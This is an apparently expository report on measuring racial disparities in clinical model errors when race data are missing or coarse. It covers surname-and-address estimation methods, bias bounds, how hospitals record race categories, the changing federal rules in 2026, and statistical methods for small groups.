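The method labeled only 37% of Black patients as Black, although its AUROC for them was 0.88. If 9% of the patients with a disease were Black and the errors were non-differential, these labels would shrink a true gap of 10 points between Black and other patients to about 5.9. The recorded labels from the survey of smokers, used in the example above, would shrink it only to 8.3. An auditor should therefore hesitate to replace recorded race with a guess from a name. Estimating race only where the field is blank is easier to justify.

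The accuracy figures depend on imperfect data. Cheng and colleagues treated the race in the registry as self-reported, but Ouyang and colleagues' comparison with Census Bureau data suggests that some entries are wrong. Cheng and colleagues also left out multiracial patients, who made up less than 0.05% of the sample because practices rarely recorded more than one race.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model on the same name and address data, which raised the label sensitivity for Black patients to 40.1%. Adding more than 1,000 other facts, including diagnoses, insurance, vital signs and procedures, raised it only to 44.2%, so names and addresses held most of the information about race. Even with all these data, the model could not reliably work out a person's race in this registry. The researchers had set out to test a common fear that any model with enough data can do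 so.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

An auditor does not have to turn the estimates into labels. A weighted FNR counts each patient as a fraction of a group member:

Weighted FNR = sum of probabilities for patients the model missed / sum of probabilities for all patients with the condition

Suppose five patients have the disease:

| Patient | Probability of being Black | Model's result |
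|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Caught |
| 2 | 0.77 | Caught |
| 3 | 0.45 | Missed |
| 4 | 0.40 | Missed |
| 5 | 0.08 | Caught |

The weighted FNR for Black patients is (0.45 + 0.40) / 2.60 = 33%. If the auditor instead labels everyone above 0.5 as Black, only the first two patients count, and the FNR is 0%. The cutoff rounds a probability of 0.77 up to 1 and 0.45 down to 0, so the audit ignores the chance that patients 3 and 4 are Black.

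Cutoffs also distort the size of each group. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) tested this on Florida's voter file. Assigning each voter to the most likely race overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

A cutoff can also make the results look more certain than they are. In the main simulation in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026), assigning each person to their most likely group produced a confidence interval 39% narrower than the correct one. That narrower interval contained the true value only 1% of the time.

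Even so, weighting does not always give a better estimate of a gap. Consider two neighborhoods, each with 1,000 patients who have the disease. One is 80% Black and 20% White, and the other is the reverse. All the patients have unlisted surnames, so the estimates of their race depend only on their address. The table compares two models. One misses 30% of patients in the mostly Black neighborhood and 20% in the other, regardless of race. The other misses 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients, regardless of neighborhood.

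| What the model's misses depend on | True Black–White gap | Gap using the most likely race | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood only | 6 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| Race only | 10 points | 6 points | 3.6 points |

When the model's miss rate depends only on neighborhood, weighting gives the right answer, but labeling everyone by the local majority exaggerates the gap, as happened with car insurance prices in North Carolina. When it depends only on race, both methods understate the gap, weighting more so. In the mostly Black neighborhood, the model misses 28% of all patients, and weighting applies that rate to both Black and White patients.

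Chasalow and colleagues prove that within a single area, assigning people to their most likely race shrinks a gap in proportion to the label's total error rate, the same attenuation factor as before. Their proof assumes the outcome is unrelated to a person's name once race and area are known. The proof does not rule out an exaggerated gap when an auditor combines areas, as the first row shows.

### Using surnames to recover the gap

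McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, explain that weighting is accurate if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and address. They consider this unlikely in most settings, because race affects people's lives in many ways that a name and address do not capture.

Their alternative, BIRDiE, assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that in one neighborhood, patients named Smith have a 77% probability of being Black and patients with another surname have a 20% probability. If the model's FNR is 27.7% for the Smiths and 22.0% for the others, the FNR differs by 5.7 percentage points and the probability of being Black differs by 57 points. Assuming everyone is Black or White, the Black–White gap in FNR must be 5.7 / 0.57 = 10 points. BIRDiE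 makes this comparison across many surnames and places at once.

The researchers tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is known. The true gap between Black and White voters' rates of Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting and 48.5 points with BIRDiE.

BIRDiE's assumption seems reasonable for a clinical model that does not use names. It is weaker for broad groups, because an Indian and a Vietnamese surname may both indicate that a patient is Asian, but patients with those surnames may have different illnesses. McCartan and colleagues offer an adjustment that uses outside data on the surnames of narrower groups. They tested BIRDiE on party registration, so their results don't show how well it would measure a clinical model's errors.

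Any of these methods can go wrong if the probabilities do not fit the patients in the calculation. A BISG probability applies to everyone with a particular name and address, but auditors calculate an FNR only from people who have the disease. If the disease is twice as common in Black people as in everyone else, the hypothetical patient's 77% probability of being Black rises to 87% once the auditor knows that she has it.

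### Calculating how wrong the result could be

Wastvedt and colleagues take a different approach, calculating how far a weighted FNR could be from the truth. Their bias formula, mentioned earlier, holds for large samples and uses five quantities:

- F is the model's FNR for all patients.
- Fw is the weighted FNR for the group.
- s is the group's true share of patients with the condition.
- e1 is the average error in the group probabilities among patients the model missed.
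- e2 is the average error among patients the model caught.

Each error is the estimated probability minus the truth, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

Bias = [F × (1 − Fw) × e1 − Fw × (1 − F) × e2] / s

An auditor who uses recorded race treats each label as a probability of 0 or 1. In the scenario with the 17.7-point gap, the record lists 561 of the 2,200 missed patients as Black, but 600 are, so the average error among missed patients is −1.8 percentage points. Among the 7,800 caught patients, the record lists 953 as Black, but 1,400 are, so the average error, e2, is −5.7 points. With F = 22%, Fw = 37% and s = 20%, the bias is about 7 points, the difference between the measured FNR of 37% and the true 30%.

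An auditor can calculate F and Fw from the audit and may find s in published disease rates. Without self-reported race, e1 and e2 are unknown, so the auditor treats them as sensitivity parameters, choosing a plausible range for each and calculating the bias at the extremes. The auditor then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data to account for chance error.

The corrected range can miss the true rate if the ranges chosen for the errors are wrong. If the auditor in this example assumed that both errors were within 2 points of zero, the corrected FNR would run from about 33% to 41%, before accounting for chance error. The true FNR of 30% lies outside that range because e2 is actually −5.7 points. A validation sample with outcomes and predictions would let the auditor estimate e1 and e2 instead of guessing.

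Wastvedt and colleagues also prove a simpler limit on the size of the bias:

Size of bias ≤ (1 + Fw) × |1 − estimated share / true share|

The shares are the group's estimated and true shares of patients with the condition. If the estimate is 2% too high or too low in relative terms, and Fw is 37%, the bias is at most 2.7 points. In the scenario above, only 1,514 of the 2,000 Black patients are recorded as Black, so the limit on the bias is 33 points, which is too large to be useful.

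The limit holds only if the total error among the missed patients is no larger than the total error among all patients with the condition. This is always true when e1 and e2 have the same sign. If the probabilities are too high for missed patients and too low for caught patients, the errors can cancel out. The estimated share would then be exactly right and the formula would give a limit of zero, even if the FNR were badly wrong. An auditor cannot check for this without knowing some patients' true race.

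In the osteoporosis audit described earlier, the ranges of the false positive rate overlapped for all four groups when the errors were 20% and related to the model's mistakes. The researchers also tested the smaller errors they had seen in health insurance data. They found little bias at the error level for the version with first names, even if the errors were related to the model's mistakes.

The audit started with six groups, but the researchers dropped Asian American and Pacific Islander patients and multiracial patients because they could not find accurate osteoporosis rates for them. They also applied the same assumed errors of 5%, 10% and 20% to every group, even though BISG is much less accurate for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The method is therefore least useful for the groups whose estimated race is least reliable.

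An audit with missing race data should also show how much its results vary for other reasons. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares audits with missing labels against complete audits, and compares pairs of complete audits that differ only in their random starting point. If the results differ as much between two complete audits as between an incomplete audit and a complete one, readers have no reason to attribute the difference to the missing labels.

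### Objections to inferring race

Patients usually have not agreed to let anyone infer their race. Some have a blank race field because nobody asked them, but others declined to answer, and estimating their race overrides that choice. An ethics board approved the study by Cheng and colleagues and waived informed consent, and the researchers kept the records on secure servers. An auditor who wants to respect refusals could estimate race only for patients who were never asked, although many records do not distinguish them from patients who declined.

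The case for inferring missing race is that leaving out patients whose race is unrecorded can hide harm to them. Kennedy reports in *Researchers Propose Framework to Ensure Equitable Healthcare Algorithms* that researchers at RAND, a research organization, argue that estimating missing race gives health systems more chances to find and reduce bias. Their examples are disease screening and payments that reward doctors for good care.

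The same estimates could also help someone discriminate. Cheng and colleagues therefore say that the need to measure disparities does not justify using the estimates to make decisions about individuals. This rule is sensible, but it depends on who holds the data. A weighted FNR needs only totals, so an auditor can delete the individual probabilities after adding them up. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) proposes a way to measure bias with BISG while protecting privacy.

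Refusing to use estimates of race or ethnicity in audits would do little to prevent their misuse, because it is no longer realistic to restrict access to the methods that produce them. BISG needs only public census tables and free software. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) presents language models as a way to infer ethnicity without the labeled training data that earlier methods needed.

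An audit can also become circular when the clinical model and the race estimate use the same data. If both use the patient's address, the measured gap may partly reflect where people live. Estimating race from diagnoses and insurance would make this worse, because clinical models often use those too, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it would add little accuracy. BIRDiE reduces the problem by comparing people with different surnames in the same place, as long as the clinical model does not use the surname.

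### Groups that nobody recorded

No correction can separate groups that a hospital merged and never recorded separately. Under the right conditions, the attenuation factor can correct a White/non-White gap, but the result is a single figure for all non-White patients. It cannot show whether the model misses Black patients more often than Asian patients, because the label does not distinguish the two groups.

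Names can supply some of the missing information. Standard BISG cannot distinguish Korean from Chinese patients because the census tables it uses have only broad groups. Chasalow and colleagues propose ℓBISG, which starts with a list of typical surnames for each group, which a language model can write. It groups similar names and infers who has them by comparing where the names are common with where each group lives. For narrower groups whose local population sizes are unknown, it first estimates those sizes from how many residents have a name on each list.

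This last step relies on the strong assumptions that the lists don't favor names from particular places and that nobody in one group has a name on another group's list. Chasalow and colleagues tested the approach on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 census, whose surnames are quite distinct. They warn that it can perform poorly for groups with overlapping names, such as English and Irish people. It would have the same problem with Brazilian and Portuguese patients, whom the Boston emergency department study counted separately.

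Auditors also often receive data without names or addresses, to protect patients' privacy. The national COVID-19 database described earlier labeled some patients only as "non-White". An auditor could not calculate their original labels from that data and would have to get them from the hospital. If the hospital recorded nothing more specific, someone would have to ask the patients.

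## Collecting and storing finer categories

An auditor cannot split a group into finer categories if its members never gave more detail, so the wording of the question and the design of the database limit every later audit.

### Asking the question

Tsalidis and colleagues recommend inviting patients to report their own race before the first visit, explaining why the hospital collects this information, and following up with those who don't answer. Staff who ask in person should have training and a script. If a patient is uncomfortable talking to a clerk, a doctor or nurse can ask instead. Because a long printed list can be daunting, Tsalidis and colleagues suggest an online form that shows matching options as the patient types.

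The hospital must also choose between one combined question and separate questions about race and Hispanic origin. A combined question lets a patient answer "Hispanic" alone, which the software at the Florida children's hospital did not allow. But some participants in OMB's consultation feared that Black Hispanic patients would feel they had to choose between the two labels. Letting people tick several boxes should solve this, although the Census Bureau test described earlier suggests that a note inviting several answers may not encourage people to give more than one.

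A good question can fail if its field is poorly named. At the Kansas City hospital that Cowden and colleagues studied, the "Ethnicity" field had only a Hispanic option, while "Nationality" was meant for ethnic background, not legal nationality. The names sometimes confused staff and families. Staff also didn't always ask about "Nationality", because the software did not require an answer.

### One patient's entry

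The hypothetical patient from the first section is Black and Korean. Suppose a clerk guessed in 2019 that she was White, and she corrected this online in 2026. A well-designed record would keep both entries:

| | Current entry | Earlier entry |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Black; Korean | White |
| Status | Answered | Not asked |
| Source | Patient | Clerk's observation |
| Method | Online form, combined question | Registration desk |
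| Date | March 3, 2026 | June 10, 2019 |

An auditor could derive all of these variables from it:

| Audit variable | Her value |
|---|---|
| Granular group | Korean; Black with no further detail |
| Coarse group, counting every answer | Asian and Black |
| Coarse group, with one category per patient | Multiracial |
| White/non-White | Non-White |
| Black/non-Black, counting any mention of Black | Black |
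| Black/non-Black, counting only "Black alone" | Non-Black |
| Self-reported | Yes |
| Recorded race at the end of 2024 | White |

The last row lets an auditor reproduce an older audit and see how much the correction changes the result. The two entries also give this patient both a recorded and a self-reported race, as in a validation sample. A hospital could build such a sample from its corrections, but the sample would overrepresent patients who return often.

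Counting every answer matters most for groups whose members usually name more than one identity. In the Kansas City survey, caregivers described 42 of 561 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, and all 42 had another identity. Moving them to a "multiracial" row would leave the American Indian or Alaska Native row empty. But counting every answer makes the rows overlap, so a patient who is both Black and Asian would be on both sides of a comparison between those groups.

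The source of each answer also matters. Cowden and colleagues found that the caregivers of 18 of 96 teenage patients gave a different answer than the teenager did, often by adding a more general or more precise term.

Staff should also record why a patient's race is missing. In the Kansas City study, 17 patients had "unknown" race, a label that covered people who refused to answer, did not know or were unavailable. With separate codes, staff would know whom to ask again and whose refusal to respect.

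### Codes that roll up

In a code hierarchy, each granular code belongs to one coarse group, so software can convert "Korean" to "Asian" automatically. Granular codes also remain usable when official categories change. The 1997 federal standard classifies Lebanese patients as White, and the 2024 standard classifies them as Middle Eastern or North African. A hospital that stores "Lebanese" can report under either standard, but one that stores only "White" can't tell which patients belong in the new category.

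Tsalidis and colleagues describe a project that is combining the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients from several hospitals. Every site used the two federal ethnicity options, but some offered more than 100 subcategories. Some sites had a single "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick every group that applied. Software can convert several ticked groups into "multiracial", but it can't recover the individual groups from a "multiracial" entry.

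England's National Health Service has long recorded ethnicity in hospital data using 16 groups from the 2001 census and two codes for a missing answer. Staff use "not stated" when they asked and the patient declined or could not choose, and "not known" when nobody asked or the patient was in no condition to answer.

The English list separates Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients, whom the American minimum categories merge as Asian. But it allows only one code per patient, and its mixed groups are fixed combinations such as "White and Black Caribbean". The hypothetical patient's code would be "any other mixed background", which preserves neither of her answers. For her, the American approach of storing each answer separately works better if the hospital's software and staff use it.

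### Do more options mean more errors?

Freed and colleagues conclude from their data on three Michigan health systems that longer lists lead to more errors. That would be a serious objection to finer categories, since an auditor gains nothing from a Korean label that is usually wrong. But longer lists also make an exact match harder, so a fairer comparison merges the options into broad groups first. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's published counts, also leave out children whose answer is missing from either source.

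| Race options | Ethnicity options | Race match, all children | Race match, both answers known | Hispanic/non-Hispanic match, both answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 79% | 89% | 97% |
| 17 | 2 | 88% | 90% | 98% |
| 49 | 10 | 82% | 90% | 85% |

When missing answers are excluded, the three systems record broad racial groups about equally well. The test was slightly harder for the two systems with longer lists, because they had a separate Middle Eastern or North African group.

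The ethnicity results are less reassuring. The system with ten ethnicity options recorded only 33% of Hispanic children as Hispanic, compared with about 80% in the other two. The researchers had already merged the ten options into two, so a stricter test cannot explain the gap. A fifth of the parents in that system left the ethnicity question blank, compared with about 2% elsewhere. The longer list may have confused people, but staff may also ask the question differently in each system, and three systems are too few to separate these explanations.

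Some exact mismatches come from overlapping options in the list. The 49-option list has separate entries for "Black", "African American" and "Black or African American". If a parent ticks one and a clerk enters another, the study counts an exact mismatch, even though both describe the child as Black. Parents reported that 71% of the children in this system were Black, so these overlaps could have lowered its exact-match rate considerably. A shorter list without overlaps would fix this, as would a hierarchy with clearly defined codes.

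Adding an option also doesn't guarantee that staff will use it. Two of the Michigan systems had a Middle Eastern or North African option. One used it for 35 of the 62 children whose parents chose that group. The other used it for only 8 of 51 and recorded 33 of the rest as White. A hospital that adopts a new category has to ask its existing patients again.

Cowden and colleagues' results show the effect of a stricter test within a single hospital, with the same staff and software. The records identified 91% of all Black children and 80% of all White children, but a far smaller share of those who also had another identity. The records are good enough for some audits of Black children but not for those of multiracial Black children.

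A hospital can therefore collect detailed answers without relying on all of them. An auditor can check how accurate the labels are at each level of the hierarchy, report results for the finer groups whose labels are reliable, and use the broader group for the rest.

### The federal categories in late 2026

OMB first issued its standard in 1977. According to the Data Foundation's *FACT SHEET*, the standard made self-identification the norm in government data, some of which had relied on observers. The 1997 revision let people choose more than one race. The 2024 revision combined the separate race and ethnicity questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. It also requires agencies to collect more detail than the seven minimum categories unless they obtain an exemption. Agencies that don't collect race data do not have to start.

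The 2024 standard is still officially in effect, but its future is uncertain:

- **September 2025:** OMB (2025) confirmed that the revision remained in effect but extended the deadline for existing data collections. Agencies now have until September 28, 2029, six months after the original March deadline mentioned earlier.
- **December 2025:** New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories.
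- **May 2026:** The Census Bureau announced that its main annual survey would use the 1997 standard, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports. The Bureau had planned to use the new categories in the 2027 survey.
- **September 2026:** News emerged of a proposal to stop asking about race in the census, described by Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*.

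Opponents of the revision include the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director. The center argues that more categories strengthen a system for classifying citizens by race. Supporters say that the old categories hide groups such as Middle Eastern Americans.

Even supporters of a Middle Eastern or North African category have to decide who belongs in it. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates for 2024 ranging from 3.1 million to 5.2 million people, depending on how researchers count ancestry, race and language.

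Ending the census question would also affect health research. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) points out that researchers need census counts to turn death counts into death rates. An auditor can calculate a model's false negative rate without the census, because the denominator comes from the patient data. But BISG needs census tables, so its estimates would become less accurate as the 2020 tables aged.

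Hospitals can collect finer categories whatever happens to the federal standard. Hudson and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires them to collect race and ethnicity data. The Commission encourages hospitals, but does not require them, to use the federal categories and add ethnic categories that suit their patients.

### What the rules for clinical software ask

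American rules cover what record software can store and what developers disclose, but they barely address whether a hospital's race data are accurate. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the federal health department (HHS, 2023).

ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for patient demographics and decision support in its HTI-1 rule. The 2024 demographics criterion required software to be able to store several races and ethnicities for each patient, record a refusal to answer, and group detailed codes into the federal categories. If a hospital with certified software offers only six options, it has therefore usually chosen a short list or never changed the one it had. Certification does not check whether staff ask patients about race and ethnicity.

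HTI-1 also introduced what ONC calls "model cards" for predictive tools supplied with certified software. Hospitals can use these to check, for example, whether a tool uses race as an input and how its developer has tried to make it fair. The requirement still applied in January 2026, when the law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) described HTI-5, a proposal to cut back certification. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* confirms that HTI-5 would remove 34 of the 60 criteria and abolish the model card requirements. The demographics criterion would stay in revised form, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*.

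ONC has since issued the final version and scheduled an information session on it for October 29, 2026. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes the rule as removing and revising requirements to reduce developers' costs. A hospital that relies on model cards should check whether the final text still requires developers to supply them.

Anti-discrimination law places a duty on the hospital rather than the software developer. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. From May 2025, it required health organizations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race as an input and to reduce their risk of discrimination. As issued, the rule did not specify which racial categories hospitals must use in an audit or how accurate their labels must be.

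In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommended testing performance in patient subgroups, including by race and ethnicity where relevant. Draft guidance is not binding, and a developer could follow this advice using a race field that nobody had checked.

### A warranty for race data

Tsalidis and colleagues want developers to state the quality of their race data on a label attached to the model. Developers would have to either describe how the data were collected or state that they don't know and cannot vouch for the data's quality. Tsalidis and colleagues expect most developers to make the second statement at first, because developers often work with old data. They hope that models with well-documented data will then become more valuable, giving developers a reason to ask hospitals for better records.

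The statement would take little effort, and it would distinguish patients' own answers from guesses and statistical estimates. But describing the method is weak evidence that the data are accurate. All three Michigan systems had procedures for recording and verifying race, but none had checked how regularly staff followed them. A developer could truthfully describe such a procedure and still have data that miss more than a quarter of Black children.

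The warranty would be more useful if it also gave each group's label sensitivity and label predictive value, estimated from a validation sample, and the share of missing entries. It would also have to cover the audit data, since the proposed wording covers only the training data. Were and colleagues propose documenting where race data came from and every change made since, which would also reveal whether an analyst had merged categories. They support "nutrition labels" that summarize a dataset's contents and gaps in a standard format.

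### Letting patients help define the groups

Hudson and colleagues ask who should choose the categories. They describe a federal category as a "contour", an outline that leaves out much of what it represents, such as a person's community, culture and social ties. Their "knowledge architecture" is a plan for hospitals to add these details together with patients and families.

A team of patients, researchers, clinicians and administrators would first review why and how the hospital collects race data. It would then decide whether it wants to study race, racism or something race stands in for, such as income or neighborhood. The team would design new questions, compare the resulting groups with the federal ones, and present the results to the communities concerned. Their feedback would shape the next version.

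This process could reveal groups that matter locally but are missing from a national list. It might also have caught the confusing "Nationality" field in Kansas City. But Hudson and colleagues present no trial of their plan and ask others to test it. If every hospital created its own groups, auditors could compare hospitals only when each new code belonged to a broader shared category.

Hudson and colleagues suggest comparing old and new categories by how well they identify outcomes such as disease. This step could also mislead an audit if a team tried many groupings and kept the one with the largest differences, because some of those differences would be due to chance. The team should choose the groups before looking at the model's errors, or test them on new patients.

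### Staff time, distrust and privacy

If a more detailed question about race adds one minute for each of 100,000 patients a year, staff will spend almost 1,700 hours on it, a little less than one full-time job. Online forms shift most of this work to patients, but staff still have to code the written answers and help people who cannot use the form. Tsalidis and colleagues knew of no publicly available training program that a hospital could adopt as is, and they suggest starting with a small pilot.

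Patients seem more willing to answer than some staff expect. Fewer than 5% of the parents approached in Michigan declined to take part, and 93% of families in the Kansas City study completed the survey. The researchers explained their purpose, so a busy clerk might get fewer responses. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk or administrator.

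Distrust can also bias the answers. Hudson and colleagues suggest that events such as deportation threats might lead people to change how they identify themselves. If immigrants avoid naming their group, adding more options will not identify them, and an audit will mostly measure how the model treats those who felt safe enough to answer. A hospital can explain that it wants the data to check the quality of care, but it should not promise that nobody else will obtain them.

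Detailed codes also make patients easier to identify. The Boston emergency department had only 250 Cuban patients among 201,000 adults, and a small clinic might have one. If an audit reported that a model had missed a disease in the clinic's only Cuban patient, it would reveal her diagnosis to anyone who knew her. Hospitals can restrict access to the detailed codes and give most users only the coarse groups. Auditors should also check that the counts for a detailed group are large enough to keep its members from being identified before they publish its results.

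## Evaluating a model on small groups

Finer race categories leave fewer patients in each group of an audit. Even if every race label is correct, a model's error rate in a small group may be too uncertain to show whether the model works well for that group.

### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a group has 774 emergency visits, and 6% of them end in death or intensive care, as in Movva and colleagues' Boston study. That is about 46 events. If the model misses 30% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the FNR is:

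30% ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 46) = 30% ± 13 points, or 17% to 43%

The other 728 visits do not narrow this interval, because the FNR includes only patients with the condition. They do narrow the interval for the false positive rate, which runs from 8% to 12% if the model wrongly flags 10% of them. The formula treats every visit as a separate person, so the true uncertainty is greater if some patients came several times.

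Comparing two groups takes more data. With FNRs of f1 and f0, the number of patients with the condition needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [f1 × (1 − f1) + f0 × (1 − f0)] / (f1 − f0)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the test would detect a true gap of this size in 80% of audits. The last column below applies when the other group is so large that its FNR is known almost exactly, as is often true of White patients.

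| True FNRs | Patients with the condition, each group | Visits per group if 6% have the outcome | Patients with the condition, small group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 20% | 1,090 | 18,200 | 590 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 4,800 | 165 |
| 40% and 20% | 79 | 1,300 | 47 |

With 46 events, an auditor can reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points, even against a very large comparison group.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate the minimum group size for testing the selection rate, which is based on all patients. If a model selects 10% of people for a benefit such as extra care but nobody from a particular group, their test can detect the disadvantage only if that group has at least 35 members.

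*KAISEN* used simulated patients across 16 diseases to test how group size affects an audit. It measured each gap as the larger of the differences in false negative rate and false positive rate. It then used the number of patients with the condition in the smallest group to calculate the smallest gap that an audit could reliably detect.

| Characteristic | Patients with the condition, smallest group | Largest gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
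|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (5 groups) | 9 | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security (2 groups) | 123 | 19 points | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age (4 groups) | 30 | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability (2 groups) | 112 | 10 points | 17 points | 16 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because one racial group had only about nine patients with the condition. The audit could have missed an age gap three times as large, so the result for age does not show that the model worked equally well at all ages. The detectable gap is only a rough guide, though. The disability gap was well below it but still significant for every disease, perhaps because the test also used false positive rates, which come from many more patients.

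These figures come from artificial data and do not estimate real disparities. But the paper's advice to report the smallest group's count and the detectable gap beside each result would also suit a real audit.

### Reporting every group with an interval

The simplest alternative to merging is to report each group separately with a confidence interval, as the study of depression in cancer patients did. The usual formula for the interval fails when counts are very small. If a model identifies all eight sick patients in a group, its FNR is 0% and the formula gives an interval of zero width, but an exact calculation gives an interval of 0% to 37%.

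Bootstrapping has the same problem, because every random sample drawn from eight caught patients contains only caught patients. *One Size Fits None* (2025) used 1,000 bootstrap samples to evaluate predictions of death and found wide intervals for many of the smaller groups. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian interval when any of the counts in the comparison is below 30. The Bayesian interval starts from a weak assumption about the rates and updates it with the data, so it still shows uncertainty when a count is zero.

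Two groups' error rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) compared error rates by race and gender and concluded from overlapping intervals that the differences were not statistically distinct, which does not necessarily follow. Suppose a model misses 30% of 200 sick patients in one group and 20% of 200 in another. The intervals for the two rates are 24% to 36% and 14% to 26%, which overlap, but the interval for the gap is 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero. An auditor should therefore report an interval for each gap as well as for each rate.

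### Why the largest gap is usually too large

If a model worked equally well for 26 groups and an auditor tested each at the 5% level, the auditor would have about a 74% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used, guards against this but requires more data. With 26 tests, the number of patients with the condition needed in each group to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 20% rises from 290 to about 575.

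*KAISEN* uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which rises along the list. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.013, 0.027, 0.035 and 0.30, the first four pass. Bonferroni would apply the 0.01 limit to all five, and only the first would pass.

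Few findings may remain after checks on the size of the difference and statistical power. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, examined 158 groups of intensive care patients to see where two models for predicting death differed most in AUROC. The difference was clearly above a preset minimum in nine groups, but only one of these, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for adequate power. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the study's vulnerability index, but the group was too small for a firm conclusion.

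An audit that reports only the largest gap has a related problem. Suppose a model misses exactly 25% of patients in every group. By chance, some groups will have a measured FNR above 25% and others below it, and the difference between the highest and lowest grows with the number of groups:

| Number of groups | Expected largest gap, 50 patients with the condition per group | Expected largest gap, 500 per group |
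|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 14 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 6 points |
| 20 | 23 points | 7 points |

The true gap is zero in every row. An auditor who replaces a binary code with 20 small groups should therefore expect a larger maximum gap even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. The same effect may explain part of the difference between the two-group and four-group results in Khor and colleagues' cancer data.

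Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. All six summary measures they tested, including the largest gap, overstated the true differences. They propose a correction for one of them, the variance of the error rates across groups:

True variance between groups ≈ measured variance − average chance variance within groups

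With 50 patients per group and a false negative rate near 25%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If the measured standard deviation is 8 points, subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of √(8² − 6.1²), or about 5 points.

Ordinary bootstrap intervals overstate how much a model's performance varies between groups, because resampling adds a second layer of chance variation. In 1,000 simulations where all groups had the same true performance, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value. Intervals corrected for both layers contained it in more than 99% of the simulations. Lum and colleagues also audited a model that predicts income from census data. Its true positive rate appeared to vary by race under the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals for that variation included zero.

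### Pooling years or hospitals

An auditor can get more events by waiting. If the group in the first example has 774 visits a year, collecting 290 events will take more than six years. By then the hospital's model, patient population or race question may have changed, so the pooled FNR may not reflect how the model performs now.

Checking smaller periods separately produces false alarms. *KAISEN* tested an alarm for detecting a growing gap between insurance groups, using three randomly generated sets of patients for each disease. At its middle setting, the alarm detected 40 of 48 simulated changes but also went off 27 times before anything had changed. All 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A hospital cannot assume that an alarm limit tuned on one population will work for another.

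Pooling data from several hospitals is faster, but it can produce a gap between racial groups even when there is none within any hospital. Suppose a model misses 20% of sick patients at one hospital and 40% at another, regardless of race. If 80% of Korean patients with the disease go to the second hospital, but only 20% of White patients do, the pooled FNR is 36% for Korean patients and 24% for White patients. The model does miss Korean patients more often, but the 12-point gap comes from the difference between the hospitals. The auditor can separate this effect from any gap within hospitals by calculating the gap at each hospital and averaging the results.

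Patients with the same label may also differ between hospitals. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from one American hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital made the model more accurate for White and Black patients but usually less accurate for those labeled "Other". Although the study tested training rather than auditing, it is a reason to check that hospitals give similar results before pooling their data.

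### Pulling small groups toward the average

A hierarchical model uses information from all groups to estimate the error rate in each one. It assumes that the groups' true FNRs are scattered around a common average, and it pulls each measured FNR toward that average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version is:

Adjusted FNR = average + w × (measured FNR − average)

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + chance variance for this group)

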